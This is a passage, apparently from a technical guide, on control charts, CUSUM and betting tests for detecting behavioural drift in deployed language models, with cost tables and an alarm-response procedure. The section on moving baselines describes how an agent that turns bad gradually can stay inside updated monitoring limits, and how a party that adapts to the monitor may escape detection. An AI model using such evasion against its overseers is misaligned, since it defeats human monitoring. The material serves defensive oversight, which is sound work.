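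In dollars, underestimating the harm is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. An operator who plans for $500 an hour checks every 33 hours. If the true harm is $2,000, this costs $22,900 a year more than the best interval would. If the true harm is $125, the excess is $5,700. Decision theorists call this excess "regret." To minimize the largest regret, the operator can average the square roots of the two ends of the range and square the result. For $125 and $2,000, this gives $781 an hour and a check every 26 or 27 hours, with a regret of about $10,000 at either end. Inventory managers face the same tradeoff between the costs of placing orders and storing goods. Kim, Hwang and Kim, in *A Study on EOQ Model Involving Estimate Errors*, derive an order size by a similar worst-case criterion.

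An operator who has chosen a checking interval by habit can run the formula backward to find what drift would have to cost to justify it. With the worked example's samples and alarm limit, daily checks make sense if drift costs about $950 an hour, or $9.50 per bad reply. Weekly checks make sense if a bad reply costs 19 cents. An operator who finds 19 cents absurdly low should check more often than weekly, even without knowing the right figure.

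Some inputs need more careful estimates than others. In a sensitivity study of the Lorenzen-Vance model with a CUSUM chart, Simpson and Keats found that four of the twelve inputs largely determined the expected cost: the drift rate, the hourly costs in and out of control, and the size of the shift. Changing those four by 30% in either direction varied the lowest achievable cost over a range equal to 85% of its original value, compared with 21% for the other eight together. These figures don't measure how much an operator loses by choosing the wrong design, though. The in-control cost adds to the total but hardly affects the best interval. The size of the shift affects almost every design choice, so it deserves the most care.

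### Woodall's criticisms

In 1986 the statistician William Woodall published a letter in *Technometrics* on the weaknesses of economic design. Simpson and Keats list four of his objections, all of which would still apply even if the operator knew every cost exactly.

The worked example can reproduce the false alarms Woodall complained about. If a false alarm costs $500 instead of $5,000, the cheapest design that samples 1,000 replies per check sounds the alarm at 16 bad ones. It checks every 49 hours and produces eight or nine false alarms a year, compared with about one real drift. Factory workers who respond to such alarms adjust machines that were running well, which makes the product more variable. An engineer who rolls back a model that hasn't drifted, or patches its prompt, can do similar damage.

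Saniga answered this objection in 1989 by minimizing cost subject to statistical limits. *Robust Economic-Statistical Design of Acceptance Control Chart* (Jafarian-Namin, Fallahnezhad and colleagues, 2019) describes these limits as a maximum probability of a false alarm, a minimum power and a maximum average time to an alarm. Suppose the operator allows one false alarm a year. With 1,000 replies, the alarm limit rises to 20 and the yearly cost rises from $33,500 to $41,700. Checking 2,000 replies every 58 hours, with an alarm at 33, also meets the requirement but costs $36,700 a year, so the operator can avoid most of the false alarms for about a tenth more than the original $33,500.

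Woodall also argued that economically designed charts are needlessly insensitive to small shifts. The worked example has this fault, since a rise from 1% to 1.5% goes undetected for about 250 hours. Saniga's limits can correct this if the operator applies them to the smallest drift that matters as well as the expected one. A CUSUM tuned to that smallest drift lowers the cost of meeting the limit.

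A third objection draws on the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who held that a manufacturer should not tolerate defects and should keep tightening process control. Under a cost model, the manufacturer accepts defects whenever preventing them would cost more than the defects do. Simpson and Keats reply that a company has to manage cost and time while it improves quality, and that Deming developed a cost model for sampling inspection. This answer is reasonable for castings, where the manufacturer pays for most of the scrap, but weaker for a chatbot, because the company saves the money while users suffer the harm. A limit on the delay can protect those users, including from harms that have no price.

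Finally, Woodall objected that the models ignore how managers' and workers' efforts affect costs and times. Neither adding limits nor searching for better designs addresses this problem. In the worked example, cutting diagnosis and repair from 24 hours to 12 would prevent $6,000 of harm a year, while checking every 33 hours instead of every 24 saves only $2,400. An operator should therefore try to shorten diagnosis and repair before fine-tuning the interval between checks, and recalculate the design when they get faster.

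### Designs close to the cheapest one

Simpson and Keats object that engineers often set statistical limits arbitrarily, before knowing how much those limits add to the cost. In one example, with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, requiring an ARL1 below 8 added very little to the cost, but requiring one below 4 raised it by about 30%. They recommend finding the cheapest design without limits and then examining designs that cost slightly more. Cost changes slowly near its minimum, so some of these designs have much better run lengths.

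Their main example is a CUSUM chart for the foundry process described earlier, with a shift of 1.25 standard deviations. The intervals below are estimates from neighboring designs in their results, and the last two rows are calculated from those estimates.

| | Cheapest design | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $142.31 | $144.23 (1.3% more) |
| Sample size | 1 | 2 |
| ARL0 | 393.9 checks | 736.0 checks |
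| ARL1 | 7.0 checks | 4.7 checks |
| Sampling interval | about 0.36 hours | about 0.56 hours |
| Time between false alarms | about 140 hours | about 410 hours |
| Mean delay | about 2.3 hours | about 2.3 hours |

Measured in checks, the alternative has rarer false alarms and detects the shift sooner. Measured in hours, its false alarms are almost three times rarer, but it detects the shift no sooner because the checks are further apart. The reduction in false alarms still justifies the 1.3% cost.

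Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay's results are a stronger reason not to measure delay in checks. In their example, paying 38% more reduces ARL1, the average number of checks needed to detect a shift, from 8.72 to 2.92. But the interval between checks grows from 0.36 hours to 1.07, so the shift is detected only about 22 minutes sooner. Operators should therefore state their limits as hours of delay and false alarms per year.

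### The error in the Lorenzen-Vance formula

The costs in both CUSUM examples come from the Lorenzen-Vance formula, which Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi showed to be wrong for charts with memory. A Shewhart chart has the same chance of detecting a drift however long it has been running. With an EWMA or CUSUM chart, that chance also depends on the running average or sum when the drift begins, which depends on all the earlier samples. The formula uses a single ARL1, usually calculated as if the drift began when the chart was started.

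In the EWMA charts that Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi tested, the limits start narrow and widen as samples accumulate. A new chart is therefore more sensitive than an old one, and the formula underestimates the delay. For an ordinary CUSUM, the formula overestimates the delay, because detection takes longest when the sum starts at zero. In the worked example, the difference is only about 7%.

The formula's cost was compared with simulations of complete cycles, from the start of monitoring to the repair, for 18 sets of costs and for charts of one measurement and of three. It was wrong by up to about 20%, with the largest errors at the smallest EWMA weight tested, r = 0.05. At r = 1, the Shewhart case, the formula and the simulation agreed to within 0.35%.

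Choosing a design by the wrong formula can raise costs by more than the formula's own error. Using such a formula to select r with the control limit fixed produced charts that cost between 0.2% and 45.6% more than the best ones. These percentages come from processes that drift every 20 or 100 hours on average and are checked every hour and a half, so they don't carry over directly to a model that drifts once a year.

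The corrected formula replaces ARL1 with an average over the drift's possible start times, weighted by their probabilities. It also replaces the false-alarm term with the expected number of false alarms per cycle. Calculating both takes so much simulation that Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi recommend simulating the cost directly. When drift is rare, a simpler remedy is to use the delay measured after a long stable period. The CUSUM delays in the worked example were measured this way.

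The error undermines only part of Simpson and Keats's result. They calculated the run lengths separately, so the rise in ARL0 from 393.9 to 736.0 doesn't depend on the formula. The 1.3% difference in cost and the claim that the first design was the cheapest both depend on it. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi list the published version of the sensitivity study among the papers that used the formula, and say such results need reappraisal.

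### Choosing a design from ranges

Simulation also suits rough cost figures, because the operator can test many possible values at once. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) already used it to compare sample sizes, intervals and alarm rules, and noted that no analytical method had found wide use in practice. For a deployed model, the procedure could run as follows:

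1. Give a low and a high value for each uncertain cost, and list several plausible sizes of drift.
2. List candidate schemes, each with an interval, a sample size and an alarm rule.
3. Simulate each scheme. Draw a random time for the drift, generate scores at the baseline rate until then and at the drifted rate afterward, and apply the alarm rule at every check. Record the checks, the false alarms and the delay, then add the time for diagnosis and repair. In Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi's tests, 10,000 cycles gave costs within 2% of those from 100,000.
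4. Discard schemes that break a limit on false alarms or delay.
5. Calculate each remaining scheme's yearly cost for every combination of low and high values. Its regret is the difference from the cheapest remaining scheme for that combination.
6. Choose the scheme whose largest regret is smallest.

The costs enter only at step 5, so the operator can change them without repeating the simulation. In the short formula, cost rises linearly with each cost figure, so the largest regret always occurs at the ends of the ranges and the operator needs to test only those.

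Checking costs may also vary widely. In *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, monitoring by hand took five times as much labor as a more automated method. The example below keeps the checking costs and drift rate from the worked example, but a bad reply costs $1.25 or $20, a false alarm costs $1,000 or $10,000, and the rate of bad replies rises to 1.5% or 4%. In *On the constrained economic design of control charts*, Celano (2011) also warns against planning for a single size of shift.

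The operator allows at most two false alarms a year and an average delay of at most ten days (240 hours) after the bad-reply rate rises to 1.5%. The Shewhart charts signal at 20 bad replies in 1,000 or 33 in 2,000. The CUSUM is the one tuned to 1.5%, and its approximate delays come from the worked example.

| Scheme | False alarms per year | Mean delay, rise to 1.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 1,000 replies every 33 hours | 0.9 | 250 hours | Too slow |
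| Shewhart, 1,000 replies every 24 hours | 1.2 | 180 hours | Allowed |
| Shewhart, 2,000 replies every 48 hours | 0.8 | 130 hours | Allowed |
| CUSUM, 1,000 replies every 12 hours | 2.4 | 47 hours | Too many false alarms |
| CUSUM, 1,000 replies every 24 hours | 1.2 | 94 hours | Allowed |
| CUSUM, 1,000 replies every 48 hours | 0.6 | 190 hours | Allowed |

The original design from the worked example exceeds the delay limit. The next table gives the yearly regret of the four remaining schemes, using whichever false-alarm cost makes the regret larger.

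| Scheme | $1.25 per bad reply, rise to 1.5% | $1.25, rise to 4% | $20, rise to 1.5% | $20, rise to 4% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 1,000 every 24 hours | $18,000 | $14,000 | $89,000 | $0 | $89,000 |
| Shewhart, 2,000 every 48 hours | $8,000 | $11,000 | $30,000 | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| CUSUM, 1,000 every 24 hours | $13,000 | $14,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| CUSUM, 1,000 every 48 hours | $0 | $0 | $81,000 | $60,000 | $81,000 |

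The operator should choose the daily CUSUM. It wastes up to $14,000 a year on unnecessary checks and false alarms if bad replies turn out to cost little. Checking every other day would be cheaper in that case, but could cost $81,000 too much if bad replies are expensive. The margin is wide enough that small errors in the CUSUM delays wouldn't change the choice.

Other criteria can lead to other designs. *Robust economic control chart design* (2002) introduced designs that take several cost and process scenarios into account, and Jafarian-Namin and colleagues choose the design with the lowest cost in the worst scenario. Without the limit on false alarms, that criterion would favor the CUSUM with checks every 12 hours, which costs $122,000 a year in the worst case, compared with $132,000 for the CUSUM with daily checks. But the criterion doesn't account for scenarios where bad replies cost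 little, in which the twice-daily scheme can cost about $50,000 more than checking every other day.

Vommi and Seetala (2007), in *A simple approach for robust economic design of control charts*, instead weight each scenario by its probability and minimize the expected cost. This uses more information, if the operator has it. Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 and both sizes of drift are equally likely. Checking every other day then has the lower expected cost only if the operator thinks there is less than about a 13% chance that the right figure is $20 rather than $1.25.

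## Handling false alarms, many measures and a moving baseline

The worked example charts a single behavior. Most operators will want to watch many, such as flattery, refusals and wrong medical advice, often separately by topic, and every added chart brings more false alarms. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations raises a false alarm at 0.27% of checks, or about once a year with daily checks. Fifty independent charts raise 50 × 0.0027 = 0.135 false alarms a day, or one every 7.4 days and 49 a year. At $5,000 each, these false alarms would cost about $246,000 a year, more than five times as much as the whole scheme in the worked example. If the system drifts once a year, 98% of the alarms are false, and engineers will soon stop investigating them.

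Measures that overlap, such as flattery and answer length, don't reduce this number. The false alarms only come in clusters.

### Watching many measures at once

The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which widens every chart's limits. To get back to one false alarm a year in total, each of the 50 charts can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.27%/50 = 0.0054%, which moves its limits from 3 to 4.04 standard deviations. On a Shewhart chart, this raises the average time to detect a small shift of one standard deviation from 44 checks to about 850. A CUSUM tuned to that shift needs a decision limit of about 8.7 standard deviations instead of 4.8, but its delay grows only from 10 checks to 18. An operator with many measures therefore has a strong reason to prefer CUSUM.

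Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, adapt it to continuous monitoring. Their procedure gives each of K measures a score that rises with the evidence of drift. It reports the k highest-scoring measures if each scores above K/(αk), where α sets the strictness. A measure that drifts alone has to pass the same threshold as under a Bonferroni correction, but when five drift together, each needs only a fifth of that score. For the CUSUMs above, that would save about three of the 18 checks.

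Under indefinite monitoring, every chart with a finite ARL0 eventually raises a false alarm, and if nothing has drifted, everything reported at that moment is false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however rare the alarms are. They propose limiting the error per unit of expected monitoring time instead. An operator who accepts a 10% error over an expected 365 days of daily checks would set α to 0.1/365, which also guarantees an ARL0 of at least 3,650 days.

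The operator can also combine all the charts into one statistic. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) compares several ways to do this in a simulation of 100 independent CUSUMs. Every scheme has an ARL0 of 5,000 checks, and the drift is one standard deviation in each affected measure. The table gives the average number of checks before the alarm.

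| Measures that drift | Any one chart above a high limit | Sum of all charts | Sum of the ten highest | Sum of the amounts above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 34.1 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

A single CUSUM with the same ARL0 would take about 14 checks, so the 99 extra charts add at least nine checks to the delay when only one measure drifts. The plain sum is best for broad drift and worst for narrow drift, because the charts for the 99 unchanged measures add noise to the chart for the one that drifted. In the ten-stream simulations in *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the sum detected the change faster than the single highest chart once three streams changed.

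A serving fault may shift many measures at once, while retraining may shift only flattery. An operator who can't predict which will happen should add up only the amounts above a floor, since that rule is never far from the best in the table. The combined alarm doesn't show which measure drifted, so the operator still needs the separate charts to find out. Operators can reduce the burden further by setting alarms only on the few behaviors that would cause real harm, and checking the other charts after one of those alarms.

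### Ready-made detectors in daily use

Monitoring software often comes with default thresholds that suit a single test. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) ran five common detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census records with 14 features. In one setting nothing changed, and in another the recorded ages rose gradually over ten days. Each figure below averages five repetitions, and the last two columns are for a rise of 20 years with 200 records a day.

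| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | The same, with 200 records | Share of drift days with an alarm | Days to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population Stability Index | 30.0 | 1.6 | 84% | 2.6 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% | 2.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% | 3.6 |
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% | 6.4 |
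| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | Never |

The Population Stability Index, a standard measure in credit scoring, raised a false alarm every day with small samples. It sorts a feature into bins, here ten, and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) across the bins. By chance alone, the index averages about 9/n for a sample of n records. With 50 records that is 0.18, just under the customary alarm threshold of 0.2, and with several features, one will nearly always exceed the threshold. With 200 records the average is 0.045. The maximum mean discrepancy test almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed every drift.

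Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it. The counts are also too low. A test with a 5% error rate should give 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, and none of the three statistical tests exceeded 0.6, so the thresholds in effect were probably stricter than the stated ones. The data weren't language-model output, but operators can still use the method. Before relying on any detector, they can run it for a simulated month on data with no drift and count the alarms.

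### Why real false-alarm rates exceed the calculated ones

The 0.27% rate assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly and that observations are independent. Neither is usually true.

An operator has to estimate the baseline from a limited number of past checks. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the exact false-alarm rate for normally distributed readings when both the average and the standard deviation come from w past checks. It is the probability that a Student t variable with w − 1 degrees of freedom lies more than k√(w/(w + 1)) from zero, where k is the limit in standard deviations. For k = 3 the formula gives these results:

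| Checks in the baseline | False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per year with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.86% | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.62% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.36% | 1.3 |
| Known exactly | 0.27% | 1.0 |

These are averages over many possible baselines. An operator has only one, and if it is inaccurate, it stays that way until someone replaces it. Suppose the operator in the worked example estimates the 1% rate of bad replies from 1,000 replies. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1.3%. The chart would then raise a false alarm at about 4% of checks, or 11 times a year, instead of 0.33%. Scoring 30,000 replies for the baseline would cost $1,500 and cut the standard error to 0.06 points. An error of that size would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 0.6%. The larger baseline is worth the cost when one false alarm costs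 $5,000.

Correlated observations have a similar effect. If 1,000 replies come from 200 conversations with five replies each, and replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the count is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times what the formula for independent replies gives. The chance of 20 or more bad replies on a normal day then rises from 0.33% to roughly 3%. The operator can avoid most of this at no extra cost by sampling one reply per conversation. Correlation between days is harder to remove, and it affects CUSUM and EWMA more because they add up successive deviations. In that case, the operator should set the limits from the scatter observed in past checks.

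### Tests by betting

The stated false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to one look at the data. An operator who looks every day and acts on the first bad result will get false alarms much more often. Tests by betting, a newer family of methods, limit the chance of a false alarm however often the operator looks.

The operator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each reply that drift has occurred, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Each reply multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio whose logarithm CUSUM adds up. In the worked example, a bad reply doubles the money and an acceptable one loses about 1% of it. Without drift the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the operator can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever turning $1 into $c. If the alarm sounds at $100, the chance of ever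 getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses the same example. In general, an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability to at most α.

If the betting began at the moment of a drift, the money would reach $100 in about 1,200 replies. But the money shrinks before a drift, and after 10,000 normal replies almost nothing is left, so it would take far too long to recover once a drift occurred. One solution is to divide the dollar among many starting dates. If the operator in the worked example starts a bet of 1/265 of a dollar at each of the year's 265 checks, a single bet has to grow 26,500-fold to reach $100. That takes roughly 2,700 replies, or 90 hours, compared with 46 hours for the CUSUM, but the chance of any false alarm during the year drops from about 58% to 1%.

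A second solution is to add a fresh dollar at every observation, so that new M = (1 + old M) × multiplier. This is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule in betting terms. Raising an alarm when M reaches 1/α then guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1/α observations. This guarantee is weaker because false alarms will still happen eventually.

Both versions need to know what to bet on. In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, introduced a method that works this out during monitoring:

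1. Using only past data, the software guesses when a change may have occurred and trains a classifier f to tell older texts from newer ones.
2. When the next text arrives, the return r is its score under f minus the average score of a calibration set of texts from the baseline period.
3. The multiplier is 1 + 0.5r, and the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α.

The software chooses f before seeing the next text, so it can change f at every step without losing the guarantee. The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. In simulations with sets of 10 to 1,000 items, false alarms were more frequent than the guarantee allows only when the smallest set was combined with the strictest target, an ARL0 of 10,000. Sets of 30 items were large enough to meet that target.

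Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes written by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe's vendor had updated its model without disclosing what changed. In all three tests, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed criterion. On the reviews, where mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the fastest monitor used a language model to propose yes/no questions and found the right question. A fixed monitor given a written description of the correct change was slow, which suggests that choosing a good measure in advance is hard even for someone who knows what will happen. On the clinical notes, monitors that used numerical representations of the text were faster, but hospital staff found the questions more useful. The questions indicated that the scribe's drafts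 contained less unnecessary content, as the doctors had noticed.

The guarantee fails if the language model that answers the questions itself drifts. The experiments also drew texts at random from the periods before and after each change, so they don't test the effect of correlation between successive texts. That omission matters because such correlation can cause false alarms. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a betting test to decide when to adjust forecasting models during operation. On artificial independent data, at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. On five real series, including weather and traffic, all 135 runs did, although the test's promised 5% limit on false alarms would allow about seven. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, but all 60 runs on artificial data without drift also raised alarms when the test used scores from the forecasting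 system it was adjusting. Successive forecasts in the main experiment overlapped almost completely, so they were far more dependent on one another than replies from separate conversations are.

Betting tests can also miss more failures. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for AI agents that operate computers, a betting test kept its false-alarm rate at 9.7%, within the guaranteed 10%. It raised alarms earlier than the CUSUM it replaced but detected fewer failures. An operator should choose a betting test when false alarms would cause serious problems or when people check the results at irregular times, and otherwise use a CUSUM with limits set by simulation. Either way, the operator should first run the complete scheme on past data from a stable period.

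### When the baseline moves

Some systems are supposed to change. An agent with memory learns from its work, and a chart with a fixed baseline flags this learning as drift. A chart can instead update its baseline continually from recent checks, but then harmful drift can become part of the baseline too.

Helm and colleagues showed both problems in a simulation of language-model agents that shared information about a changing world. With fixed limits, the chart raised repeated alarms when the agents were only learning. With limits based on the latest 200 readings, these alarms largely disappeared, and the chart still detected an agent that suddenly began to give false answers. But when an agent turned bad slowly enough, the readings stayed mostly within the updated limits while the honest agents became less accurate.

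They prove that updated charts have this weakness under simplifying assumptions. Their own simulations violate one of these assumptions, that readings are independent. They also conjecture that no monitoring method can both accept legitimate learning and detect every adversary, but nobody has proved this.

When a chart's baseline is updated, even an innocent, sudden drift must be detected before the baseline consists entirely of readings from after the drift. After that, the chart raises alarms no more often than it would for a healthy system. The baseline period should therefore be several times longer than the expected detection delay for the smallest drift that matters. In the worked example, a Shewhart chart takes about 250 hours to detect a rise to 1.5%, so a baseline covering the latest two weeks would be too short.

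Keeping a fixed and an updated chart side by side requires no additional scoring. To keep the total number of false alarms the same, the operator can widen both sets of limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations. The combination of alarms then helps with the diagnosis:

| Fixed chart | Updated chart | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change, such as a faulty release |
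| Alarm | No alarm | A gradual change, either useful learning or slow harm |
| No alarm | Alarm | A sudden change that leaves behavior close to the original, such as the reversal of an earlier drift |

The second row requires a person to read samples and decide whether the change is acceptable, because the charts can't distinguish learning from harm. An updated baseline suits measures of an agent's topics, tone or use of tools, since learning can legitimately change these. A chart of dangerous medical advice should keep a fixed baseline, because it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for an increase. Using both baselines still doesn't guarantee that the monitoring will detect a party that deliberately adapts to it.

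### Settings and baselines that do not transfer

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) suggests that it is unsafe to keep the old chart settings when replacing one model with another. Şenol had three models track budgets, inventories and similar records through 100-turn conversations in which the questions became harder or easier at scheduled points. Şenol tuned a CUSUM of accuracy on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns, it caught 6 of 18 drifts on one of these two models and 1 of 18 on the other.

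The chart failed partly because of its design. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some drifts began at turn 34. A revised CUSUM without this restriction caught 14 and 15 of the 18 drifts. But it raised false alarms in 3 of 12 stable Llama conversations, compared with none of 12 for the model Şenol had tuned it on.

A single conversation also contains too little data. With 80% baseline accuracy, a 5% false-alarm rate and an average over 20 turns, accuracy has to fall by about 24 percentage points before a single check has an 80% chance of detecting the change. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. Operators should therefore pool conversations before they chart accuracy.

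The study includes an extreme case of a bad baseline. When the models had to rely on the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The fault was already developing during the period that should have defined normal behavior. Measures that can be computed without knowing the correct answers gave little warning. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question several times, the similarity of its written reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell. Agreement between its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. These are small, older models, and newer ones may keep track of a conversation for longer, but an operator should still have people check the baseline period for faults before using it.

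A few trial runs without a false alarm don't show that false alarms are rare. If n runs without drift produce no alarm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate per run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two runs and 22% for twelve. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 such runs.

### What to do after an alarm

The cheapest explanations should come first, because about half of all alarms in the worked example are false.

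1. **Rerun the sample.** Score a new and larger sample immediately. In the worked example, 2,000 new replies cost about $120 to check, compared with $5,000 for an investigation. If 33 or more are bad, the probability of a real drift rises from 53% to over 99%. If fewer are bad, it falls to about 11%, assuming that the drift would have doubled the rate. A rise to only 1.5% would escape the second sample about two times in three, so the operator should watch the next few checks closely. A short fault may also have ended already, which is a reason to keep the replies that caused the alarm.

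2. **Check the judge and the probes.** Have the current judge rescore stored replies from the baseline period. If it now flags more of them, the judge has changed. Confirm that the probes, the sampling settings and the scoring software are the same as before, and count failed requests, since a default score for failures can look like drift. People should also label some of the new replies. glide-py's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a software tutorial, builds this into routine monitoring by sending a random part of each week's judged conversations to human reviewers.

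3. **Compare versions.** Send the same probes to the current version and to the last one known to be good, and use the same judge for both. If only the current version does worse, search the release log around the date that the CUSUM suggests. If both do equally well on the probes, look for a change in what users ask. A customer without access to the old version can compare the new answers with stored ones.

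4. **Decide on a rollback.** At $500 an hour, waiting 24 hours for a full diagnosis costs $12,000 in harm if the drift is real. After a confirmed alarm, an operator should therefore roll back before completing the diagnosis if a rollback costs less than that and the comparison shows that the old version is better. The response can also come in degrees. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* describes a system that labels a few recent cases to calculate an upper bound on the current risk. While the bound is acceptable, the system makes only cheap corrections. Above the limit, it hands cases to people and then moves on to a rollback or retraining. It had almost no safety violations in tests on image data and an artificial stream. Fully automatic responses need caution, though. In Han and Qu's weather experiment, the automatic reaction to alarms turned a brief error into a complete breakdown in all six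 runs with two of the three forecasting models.

5. **Set a new baseline.** Do this only after the repair has proved successful or someone has accepted the change as legitimate. Exclude all data from the drift period, collect enough new replies to keep the false-alarm rate close to its design value, and recalculate the limits. Record who accepted the new baseline and why, and keep the old one for comparison. Otherwise a series of small changes, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

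## Changing the sampling rate as evidence comes in

The scheme in the worked example leaves 33 hours between checks, whether the last 1,000 replies contained five bad ones or 19. But 19 bad replies are about 25 times as likely if the failure rate has doubled as if it hasn't. An operator can often detect drift sooner for the same money by checking again quickly after a high count and waiting longer after a low one.

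### Two intervals instead of one

The simplest version uses two waiting times. In the worked example, the operator could wait about 39 hours after a sample with 12 or fewer bad replies, and only 8 hours after one with 13 to 19. Twenty or more bad replies still trigger an alarm. Before any drift, about 80% of samples lead to the long wait, so the average interval is still 33 hours. The numbers of checks and false alarms also stay the same.

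The delay between a drift and the alarm has two parts. The first is the wait until the next check, which averages Σpd² / (2Σpd), where p is the share of intervals with length d. It grows from 16.5 hours to 19, because a drift is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. The second is the time from that check to the alarm. It shrinks from 29 hours to 9, because when a check of a drifted system doesn't raise the alarm, the count is nearly always high enough to make the next wait short.

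| True rate after drift | Mean delay, every 33 hours | Mean delay, 8 or 39 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 250 hours | 144 hours |
| 2% | 46 hours | 28 hours |
| 4% | 17 hours | 19 hours |

The scheme's yearly cost falls from $45,800 to about $37,000, less than the $39,600 for checking 2,000 replies every 63 hours. The plain Shewhart chart with two sampling intervals detects a rise to 1.5% nearly as quickly as a CUSUM with a fixed interval, which takes about 130 hours.

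Switching between two intervals helps little if a single sample already catches most drifts. With 2,000 replies every 63 hours, only about 8 hours of the average delay come after the first check, so a shorter wait can't reduce the delay much. For very large drifts the rule is slightly harmful, as the last row shows.

The short wait could be cut to one hour for a chatbot that produces 10,000 replies an hour. This would lower the delay at a 2% failure rate to 24 hours. But if an unusual batch of users caused the high count, a sample taken an hour later may contain the same users and produce a false alarm. Waiting eight hours gives such disturbances some time to pass.

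### The two-threshold rule

A two-interval chart uses only the latest sample to choose the next wait. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) use all the evidence so far. They look for the rule with the shortest average detection delay, subject to limits on the probability of a false alarm and on the average number of observations used before the drift. Observations after the drift don't count toward the second limit, because the operator wants to use many of them for a short time.

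Their rule extends Shiryaev's, which raises an alarm when the probability p that a drift has already begun passes a threshold, here called A. They add a lower threshold, B, which decides what happens at each possible observation:

- If p is at B or above, take the observation and update p as in Shiryaev's rule.
- If p is below B, skip the observation and set p to p + (1 − p) × ρ, where ρ is the chance that a drift begins in one step.

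During a skip, p rises because a drift could have started in the meantime. The number of skipped observations is ln((1 − p)/(1 − B)) / −ln(1 − ρ), rounded up. If ρ is 1% and B is 20%, a sample that lowers p to 10% leads to 12 skipped observations, and one that lowers it to 2% leads to 21.

In most practical cases the operator can set the thresholds separately, choosing A to meet the false-alarm limit and B to meet the budget. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that for a fixed budget, the detection delay approaches the minimum possible as false alarms become rarer.

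The savings are also large at realistic settings. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, with a shift of one standard deviation and a false-alarm probability of 0.01%, the rule used 25% fewer observations than Shiryaev's with about the same delay. With a 10% longer delay, it used up to 70% fewer. Veeravalli and Banerjee's later survey gives a more cautious estimate: a delay within 10% of the full-sampling rule's, with less than half as many observations.

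Skipping half of the observations at random works much worse than the two-threshold rule. When drift is rare, nearly all the evidence for it comes from the observations. Random skipping discards half of that evidence even after the drift begins, which roughly doubles the detection delay. The two-threshold rule skips observations mostly before the drift, when there is nothing to detect yet.

Sampling too little before a drift makes detection much slower. In simulations of a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, with ρ at 1% and a false-alarm probability of about 0.1%, the delay was 32 observations when the rule used 35% of the observations before the drift, and 250 when it used 0.33%.

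### DE-CUSUM

The two-threshold rule needs a value for ρ, which few operators know well. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, replace it with a number that the operator chooses. Their rule, DE-CUSUM, works like an ordinary CUSUM as long as the sum is zero or more. But where CUSUM resets a negative sum to zero, DE-CUSUM keeps it and skips observations until the sum has climbed back:

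1. If the sum W is zero or more, take the observation and add its score to W, as in CUSUM.
2. If W is below zero, skip the observation and add a fixed amount μ to W, stopping at zero.
3. Raise an alarm when W exceeds the decision limit H.

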